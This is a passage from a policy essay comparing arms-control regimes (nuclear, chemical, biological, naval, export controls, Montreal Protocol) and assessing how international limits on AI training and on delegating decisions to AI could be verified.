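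The 2015 Iran deal included a way round the Security Council veto, which Baruch had also tried to overcome. If a party complained that Iran had broken the deal, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025. The sanctions returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, and the mechanism had no way to make them enforce the sanctions.

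In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. In September Iran agreed in Cairo to procedures for new inspections but cancelled the arrangement in November, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which the Iranian news site Tabnak presents as the text of an IAEA report. A second war began in February 2026.

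The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that by 13 November 2026, the agency still could not locate or check 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium that Iran had held before the first attack. The uranium was enriched to 60%, so it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, which by the agency's measure would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. Since then they have visited the Bushehr power plant, but Iran has kept them out of the other main sites.

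The agency says it can't rule out that Iran has diverted material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this shows a failure of control but doesn't prove that Iran is making a bomb. It also describes an enrichment facility at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the attacks began, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the facility is.

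The war has made it harder to argue, as West German officials could in 1967, that openness protects a state from attack. Both military campaigns followed critical IAEA findings, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover. In November Iran objected to an American offer of $20 million for information about its nuclear work, arguing that the money could tempt inspectors to spy. Iran had broken its obligations before the bombing, so it is not an example of honest disclosure. Other governments may still conclude that telling inspectors where a facility is could help an enemy target it.

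Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. Russia and China can veto new sanctions. Iranian legislators have drafted a bill to leave the NPT. On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament would pass it quickly if the country's leadership decided to leave, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026).

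### How the chemical weapons ban works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans all 193 of its members from developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons, unlike the NPT, which allows some members to have nuclear weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members comply with the convention.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore keep tonnes of chlorine to treat water, but an army may not put any in a bomb. The definition also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

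Inspectors can't check the purpose of every chemical in the world, so they concentrate on three lists, called schedules:

| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none | A country may hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Companies declare larger amounts, and inspectors visit the biggest users and producers |
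| 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War | Plastics | Companies declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors can visit sites that make more than 200 |

The OPCW can also inspect large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because a company could convert some of these plants to weapons production. It inspects a couple of hundred industrial sites a year out of several thousand, so many plants go years without a visit. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

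The convention's greatest success is the destruction of old weapons. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors verified their destruction, which ended when the United States eliminated the last of its stockpile in July 2023. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* confirms that all stockpiles declared by then had been destroyed. This success did not extend to weapons that governments had not declared.

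Challenge inspections are meant to find such weapons. Any member that suspects another of cheating can request one, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can still shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

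No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused state may also retaliate with a request of its own. Wasil and colleagues still say that the authority to conduct these inspections has been crucial to the regime's effectiveness. The possibility of an inspection could deter cheating, but they give no example of this, and it didn't deter Syria.

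### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 civilians. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. The government also kept using chemical weapons, including chlorine, which is not on the schedules.

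The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time it had imposed that penalty on a member. The suspension mattered little to a government fighting to survive, and Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect Syria from stronger measures.

Inspectors made much more progress after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them into sites that had been closed to them. A UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 sites besides the 26 declared ones may have had a role in the programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and in July it restored Syria's voting rights, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).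 Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

The inspectors had known for a decade that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They found the bombs when a Syrian government decided to help them, which suggests that even a strong legal right of access depends heavily on the cooperation of the state being inspected.

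### Why some technologies are easier to control

Vaynman and Volpe argue that how well states can control a dual-use technology depends largely on two of its features. One is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they look alike, only close inspection will reveal cheating. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, inspectors checking one thing will see many others, so states will be reluctant to let them in.

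They tested this on 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases in all:

| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Cases | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrowly | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with few obstacles |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrowly | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections |
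| Easy to tell apart | Widely | 16 | Warships, aircraft | Many agreements, which states checked through their own intelligence or limited inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Widely | 5 | Drones, cyber weapons | Hardly any agreements |

They call the last combination a "dead zone", because the inspections that would reveal cheating would also expose too many secrets.

Long-range missiles provide the most persuasive evidence, because they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known launch sites. American intelligence could now tell them apart. The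 United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries then agreed on missile limits. Relations and satellite cameras had also improved, so the visible differences may not fully explain the agreement, but American intelligence reports specifically mentioned them.

The classification of chemicals is less convincing. Vaynman and Volpe say that chemical and biological weapons both have a narrow role in armies, while the civilian industries behind them are everywhere. Yet they class chemicals as narrowly used and modern biotechnology as widely used. If chemicals belonged with biotechnology, one of the world's strongest inspection regimes would fall in the dead zone. The theory is therefore better at predicting the difficulties negotiators will face than whether they will succeed.

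### Applying both tests to decisions

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code and AI will become part of almost everything. Their argument concerns AI as a technology, but a limit on delegation also has to distinguish between uses of the same machine, according to whether a person or the machine decides.

Weapons that need human approval to fire are even harder to tell apart from those that don't. Vaynman and Volpe judge how distinguishable a technology is by its physical form, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. A drone that waits for approval before firing can look exactly like one that doesn't, come from the same factory and stand on the same airfield. Converting it may only require changing a setting. The IAEA can catch a breakout because turning highly enriched uranium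 into a bomb takes weeks, but inspectors could not visit often enough to catch an army that could remove human approval in a second.

The risk of exposing secrets is also high. To check that officers approve attacks, an inspector might need to see what the sensors detected, how the software ranked the targets and how long the officers took to respond. An enemy could use all of this in a war. A bank inspector, by contrast, would usually work for the bank's own government, which can demand the files and keep them confidential. The dead zone is therefore mainly a problem for agreements between rival states.

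Nuclear launches look more promising on the second test, because the systems that control them do one job and are separate from most other military equipment. But Vaynman and Volpe's test mainly measures whether an inspection would reveal secrets about *other* equipment. An inspector who learned how a launch order reaches a submarine might also learn how to block it, so states would probably still refuse such inspections.

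Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of which systems they possess. Other states would then watch for the effects of an action, though they could respond only after the damage was done. Those effects would not show whether a state had broken a limit on delegation, because a missile leaves the same crater whether a person or a machine chose the target. States could more easily monitor compliance with a rule about where autonomous weapons may operate, such as a ban on sending them across a border. Such a rule would limit the harm from delegation without requiring states to establish who made a particular decision.

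### What can AI agreements borrow?

Wasil and colleagues studied the nuclear and chemical regimes along with three other arrangements and drew six main lessons for AI:

- An agreement needs strong verification.
- Its governing body should balance the most advanced countries against the world's regions. The IAEA's board, for example, has 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected ones.
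- Inspections have to protect legitimate secrets.
- The rules must keep up with the technology.
- Members should gain something by joining, such as help with peaceful uses.
- Enforcement is difficult, and usually depends on the Security Council or individual governments.

The evidence for the first lesson is strong. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a vast Soviet programme went undetected under it. But North Korea and Syria show that verification is of little use when nobody will act on the findings, so the last lesson deserves as much weight as the first.

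Wasil (2024) adds in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that compliance rises and falls with relations between the great powers. He considers an agreement worthwhile even if it doesn't last, because it could give scientists time to learn how to control advanced AI. A temporary limit on delegation would be less useful for this purpose, since armies could stop keeping people in charge as soon as it expired, however long it had lasted. It would still prevent some accidents in the meantime.

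Critics object to the nuclear comparison itself, and Hatz reports their main arguments. They say that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, and that software is harder to find than uranium. They also say that private companies lead AI research, whereas governments led nuclear research, and that AI changes faster than institutions can. Finally, they argue that nothing has created a shared fear of AI comparable to the fear of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

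Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful because it gives researchers a vocabulary for deterrence and arms control, helps them recognise plans that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once took similar ones seriously. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would work. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory closely, or without making recommendations, so the review probably overrepresents supporters of the comparison.

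How well the comparison fits depends on what states want to control. Vermeer argues that nuclear-style governance could suit AI that threatens widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical equipment that others can monitor. Training the most powerful AI models may meet these conditions, because it requires large data centres with specialised chips. Handing a decision to an existing model usually doesn't meet them. A decision to let a machine fire, for example, uses up no material that inspectors could track the way they track uranium from the mine to the reactor.

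## What do regimes without inspections, and regimes built on trade, show?

Governments banned biological weapons without appointing inspectors, even though germs are almost as hard to track as decisions, because someone can grow a large stock from a few cells within days. Other regimes have limited warships that anyone could count, refused to sell advanced chips to a rival, or made trade depend on membership. These regimes had very different results, which suggest what a limit on delegating decisions to AI would need if rivals kept inspectors out of their command posts.

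### A ban without inspectors

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. The weapons were unreliable in battle, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. A worldwide ban would also keep a cheap weapon of mass destruction away from poorer countries. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or keep biological agents except in types and quantities that suit peaceful purposes. It now has 189 members, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026).

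A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, a permanent member, set up Biopreparat soon after signing the convention. The organisation claimed to make civilian medicines while it developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

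In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, but the United States had no right to visit it. As Wasil and colleagues note, defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. The most important was Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who fled to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

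From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have made countries declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors wouldn't catch cheats and that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defences against biological attack. The talks then collapsed.

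The first objection has some force, since a tank that grows a vaccine can also grow anthrax. But a visit can still help establish what happened after something has gone wrong. When outside scientists finally went to Sverdlovsk in 1992, they found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, which contaminated meat could not explain. Chemical companies also have trade secrets, yet they had accepted inspections under the chemical weapons ban.

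The convention may still have done some good. No government today openly claims a right to biological weapons, so a country that wants them has to work in secret and risk disgrace. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from the treaty and how much from the weapons' limited military value. Iraq, which had signed the convention but not ratified it, filled bombs with anthrax before the Gulf War.

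A treaty in which armies merely promised that people would approve every attack would have the same weakness, and cheating would be even easier because nobody would have to build a laboratory. To detect it, outsiders would probably depend on people like Pasechnik or the Israeli officers who described Lavender to journalists.

### How common are unchecked agreements?

Many arms control agreements have no inspectors. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden released a database of arms control agreements in 2024 and extended it in 2025. The Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes separate datasets on the agreements, the weapons and facilities they limit, and the mechanisms for verifying compliance. In April 2026 about 60 researchers, students and arms control professionals spent two days using the database to draw lessons for AI.

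One team, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

- **Verified compliance:** an independent body has access rights and can confirm what states report.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- **Consultation:** states can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
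- **None:** the agreement provides for no oversight at all.

Nearly 40% of the agreements, or about 50, fell into the lowest level. In its heading, the team describes this as 40% of all regulated weapons, but the share of weapons without oversight could be much higher or lower, because one agreement can cover a dozen kinds of weapon and another a few ships on a lake.

Two other teams examined the 99 verification mechanisms in the database. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) found them in 33 agreements, and *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) found them in 31. On either count, about a quarter of the 128 agreements have real verification, while roughly a third have only self-reporting or consultation.

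Tefera and colleagues also apply their categories more loosely than they define them. Their definition of verified compliance requires an independent body to do the verifying, but their examples include the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other. Chennery and colleagues find that the parties do the checking themselves in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-country agreements. Tefera and colleagues don't explain how they placed agreements that fit more than one level, so their 40% is best read as a rough estimate.

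An agreement can also last without inspections. The Rush–Bagot Agreement of 1817, which limited American and British warships on the Great Lakes, created no inspectorate and is still in force. Each side could see the other's ships, and after a few decades neither had much reason to cheat.

Tefera and colleagues also report that states made 17 agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. They infer that verification requires rivals who feel very vulnerable but somewhat trust each other. That fits the end of the Cold War, though new agreements may also have become rarer because the 1990s treaties had already covered the most obvious weapons.

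*Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found no significant relationship, in the same database, between how many verification mechanisms an agreement has and how many of its signatories never ratified it. This doesn't rule out that strict inspections put states off joining, because the database contains only agreements that states concluded. It therefore omits the biological weapons protocol, which was never concluded, partly because of its inspections.

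### Counting battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned fleets of new battleships that they could hardly afford. Japan's navy already took about a third of the government's budget. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the three countries agreed with France and Italy to limit the total weight of their battleships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of the five would start a new battleship for ten years, and no new one could exceed 35,000 tons.

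The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign naval officers could watch. The five signatories scrapped dozens of ships, some of them unfinished, and the battleship race stopped for more than a decade.

The rivalry moved to cruisers, which are smaller warships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number a country could have, so navies began building many cruisers close to that size. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well, but France and Italy didn't accept those limits.

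Some navies also cheated on the weight of their ships, which is harder to see than the number of ships. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar, where British dockyard workers discovered that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit.

Japan had accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States, with its much larger economy, could have built far more than five ships for every three of Japan's. Many Japanese naval officers still considered the quota a humiliation because it denied Japan equality. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, which weighed almost twice the old maximum.

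The treaty saved its members a great deal of money for 14 years, but it could not keep Japan from leaving once Japan no longer wanted the bargain. The notice period gave Japan's rivals time to respond. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period for leaving an agreement that limits the computing power developers may use to train AI. He suggests four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. Members could use the time to stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up.

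An army can stop requiring human approval without building anything, so a notice period would matter only if the army announced the change before making it. The cruiser example is the more useful warning. If states reserved only the decision to fire for humans, armies would have a reason to automate everything that leads up to it, including choosing targets and ranking threats. The officer would still decide whether to fire, but the automated steps would already have largely determined her decision.

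### Refusing to sell

A state that leads in a technology can use export controls to keep it from rivals without giving it up itself. The main international forum for these controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Its 42 members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods that need control, and each government then decides for itself what to sell.

Wassenaar's lists change only by consensus among its members, which include Russia but not China. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates. In 2024 the United States and several partners introduced similar controls on quantum computers without waiting for consensus.

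The American chip rules don't depend on Wassenaar either. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules a year later. Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries, and smugglers moved chips into China.

A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close these gaps. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750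 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

The rule can apply to chips already installed. A data centre in Brazil that bought them for local customers needs American permission to rent that much computing power to a Chinese company. Exporting the chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or the United Arab Emirates also requires a licence, with exceptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

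These rules restrict who may buy computing power from American companies or use their chips, but not what American companies or the US military may delegate to AI. The government can also loosen them whenever it likes. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the Bureau's presumption of refusing licences for certain chips with a review of each case. Under one condition in the Federal Register, a company may ship no more than half as many of a chip to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. Two months earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had suspended for a year a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China postponed its own new controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers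 need.

It is uncertain how much the controls have slowed China. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said that a lack of advanced chips held his company back more than a lack of money. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months, but nobody knows what the lead would have been without the controls. The controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop chips that Washington can't withhold.

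Export controls can make an agreement harder to reach, because the rival may see any proposed limit as another attempt to keep it behind, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. The latest rule came out just as President Trump set off to meet President Xi Jinping. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings, so he may have intended the rule as leverage. The 2025 truce suggests that such leverage can produce a bargain, but each side gave up a control it had only just introduced, and neither accepted a lasting limit on its own technology.

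A chip shortage limits how many AI agents a country can run, but not how much authority it gives them. Falling behind could even tempt the country to give them more.

### Making it pay to join

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Any country that stopped using CFCs would pay the full cost of doing so but share the benefit with the rest of the world.

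For the richest countries, however, acting was worth the cost even if nobody else did. The American government estimated that acting alone would bring benefits worth about $1.4 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. In the two-state model's terms, *h* was far greater than *a*. The American manufacturer DuPont, which was well placed to sell substitutes, came to support international limits in 1986.

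Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries had to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Poorer countries got ten more years. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the protocol. Later they also stopped exporting CFCs to those countries and buying products from them that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. In 1990 members created a fund to cover the extra costs of poorer countries, and it has since provided more than $4 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for such help.

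The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade limits changed countries' incentives, because staying outside became more expensive with each country that joined. Suppose a country gains 3 by continuing to use CFCs but loses 0.5 in trade for each of its ten trading partners that has joined. With five partners inside, it does better outside. At six it breaks even, and at seven it does better by joining. If the fund pays it 1 for joining, it breaks even when four partners have joined.

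Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

Countries relied on atmospheric measurements as well as one another's reports. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers.

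### What helped these regimes hold

| Regime | Can others count what it limits? | Cost of staying outside | Gain from joining | How the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Disgrace, if anyone finds out | Promises of help with peaceful biology | Reviews every five years, by consensus |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships yes, their exact weight less so | An expensive race against richer rivals | Lower naval spending | A new treaty |
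| American chip controls | Chips yes, rented computing power less so | None, since a rival can't join | None for the rival | The US government decides alone |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, from a small number of producers and from the air | Loss of trade with members | Money and extra time | A two-thirds vote can tighten existing limits |

The Montreal Protocol has all four advantages and the best results, but four famous cases can't show which advantages mattered. Four advantages, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of those. The protocol also had other advantages, such as affordable substitutes and a danger that rich countries wanted to remove anyway. Causation may also run the other way, since governments that already want a regime to succeed are more willing to pay for it. The four advantages are therefore better used as questions to ask about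 a proposed limit than as a recipe.

Rules on delegation may be easier to keep up to date than rules on most technologies. Leklem and Maheshwari warn that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need constant revision. A limit on computing power would quickly become outdated for the same reason. But a rule that only people may order a nuclear launch doesn't depend on how good the software is. Members would mainly have to revise what counts as making the decision, as the EU's court did when it treated SCHUFA's scores as decisions.

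Deciding who should have the power to revise it is harder. When members of the Montreal Protocol vote to speed up an agreed reduction, the decision binds even those who voted against it, and a great power would hardly accept that for its weapons. Tefera and colleagues describe how frustrated governments began negotiating a ban on cluster munitions in 2007, with voting allowed and a two-year deadline. The treaty has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China have not signed.

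Countries that join an agreement to limit delegation would also need a benefit that outsiders don't get. The main benefit of keeping people in charge of weapons is a lower risk of accidental war, which a country enjoys whether or not it joins, just as every country benefits from the ozone layer. Early-warning data and advanced chips could be reserved for members. The November rule shows that a government can attach conditions to chips even after the chips have been exported. The United States could license chips for countries whose AI companies let only people approve large training runs. Other countries would have good reason to refuse unless American companies met the same condition.

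Trade penalties are less promising. The Montreal negotiators also considered banning goods that non-members had made with CFCs but that no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. In 1993 members concluded that a ban wasn't feasible. Nearly every limit on delegation has the same problem. An AI model, for example, is the same file whether a person or an agent approved its training.

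That also makes delegated decisions hard to count. A state could count the officers assigned to a rival's missile sites, much as naval officers once counted battleships under construction, but the number would stay the same if the rival kept every officer at her post and let the software decide.

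## Could a limit on AI decision-making be verified?

Since counting officers can't show who decides, governments that fear a launch ordered by software might prefer to limit something easier to check. They could limit any of three things:

- Capability: no country may train an AI model above a certain size, so software never becomes good enough for anyone to trust it with a launch.
- Deployment: countries may train any model they like, but may not install AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons.
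- The decision: AI may track missiles and advise commanders, but only a person may order a launch.

A rule limiting which decisions AI can make most directly addresses the fear of handing over too much, but it is harder to verify than a rule on training or running models. Training a powerful model takes a building full of chips and running a finished one takes a computer or two, while a decision may leave no physical trace.

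### Watching the chips

Developers train the most powerful models on thousands of specialised chips that run for months. Few factories can make these chips, and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a town. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain how rival states could take advantage of this. Each state would declare what its chips had done, and the others would check four things:

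1. The chips really produced the declared models and outputs.
2. Those models meet the agreed rules, for example by passing a safety test.
3. The declared work accounts for all the time that chips in known data centres were running.
4. The state has no hidden data centres and no scattered chips working together.

Auditing how chips' time is used resembles the way nuclear inspectors audit plutonium. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm that declared work used 6.9 million, only 300,000 remain, too few for a forbidden training run that needs a million. But four such data centres would together have 1.2 million, enough for the run, so inspectors have to add up the unaccounted hours across the whole country.

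Inspectors could confirm the declared work by repeating a sample of it and comparing the results. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this requires computers that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order".

Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, or they could check a chip's location remotely by having a server send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a worldwide system of this kind would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key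 could reply in its place from somewhere else.

Baker and colleagues combine such tools into six layers. They argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips record what they have run | Unsolved engineering problems, and a rival may not trust the manufacturer |
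| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how hard the chips are working | Inspectors also need trusted computers to check the declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
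| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | A government can't easily prove its findings to others |

The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise conclude that most of the tools need years of development, but that physical access can often take their place. A government could therefore admit inspectors to its data centres instead of waiting for better chips.

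### Will the tools be ready in time?

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related tools on a four-step scale, from usable by governments now to still speculative. Inspections, cloud companies' billing records and basic power monitoring are ready. Meters that count a chip's operations securely, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, still need research, although a treaty between many countries would need them most. Ansari relies on an estimate that tools built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

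If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would therefore be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can demand such features because few companies manufacture the chips, but Ansari suggests that this advantage could end as early as 2032 or as late as 2036. The ratings and dates are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further ahead. Even so, the estimates suggest that governments can't wait for a treaty before developing the tools to check it.

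Some accuracy figures also make monitoring look more reliable than it is. According to Ansari, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, including 10 undeclared training runs. If the software is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds of job, it will catch nine or ten of the training runs but also flag about 50 harmless jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

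Ansari argues that tampering with the chips doesn't have to be impossible, as long as it leaves evidence, as breaking a seal in a nuclear plant does. A government laboratory could secretly alter a few chips, but could hardly alter thousands one by one. The greater danger is that a state hides a flaw in the design, so that every chip is made with it.

### A treaty that would cap training

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned many of these ideas into a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The American institute regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead the agreement and persuade or pressure other countries to join.

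The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but could train them further only up to 10²³ operations.

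Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to place it in a monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster below the limit would be too slow for forbidden training. But clusters just above the limit would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. For small clusters, each government would have to search its own territory, using sales records and the police, while foreign inspectors watched.

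The cap would limit delegation only indirectly. If models stopped improving, companies and armies would have less reason to hand over decisions that today's models handle badly. They could still hand over every decision that existing models can make. A bank could replace all its loan officers with a model that was already in use when the treaty took effect.

In one case, however, the draft reserves a decision for people. A training run that needs approval can't begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have agreed in writing. This is easy to verify because the rival's inspectors take part in the decision. The arrangement works because a training run can wait a few days, but it couldn't be extended to military attacks, since no army would let a foreign inspector approve them.

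### What the treaty would cost

Scher and colleagues admit their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets. They also propose to ban research that makes AI more capable, although they say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They consider the ban necessary because better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to about a third of the previous year's amount each year. At that rate, in just over four years a run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip in less than three years.

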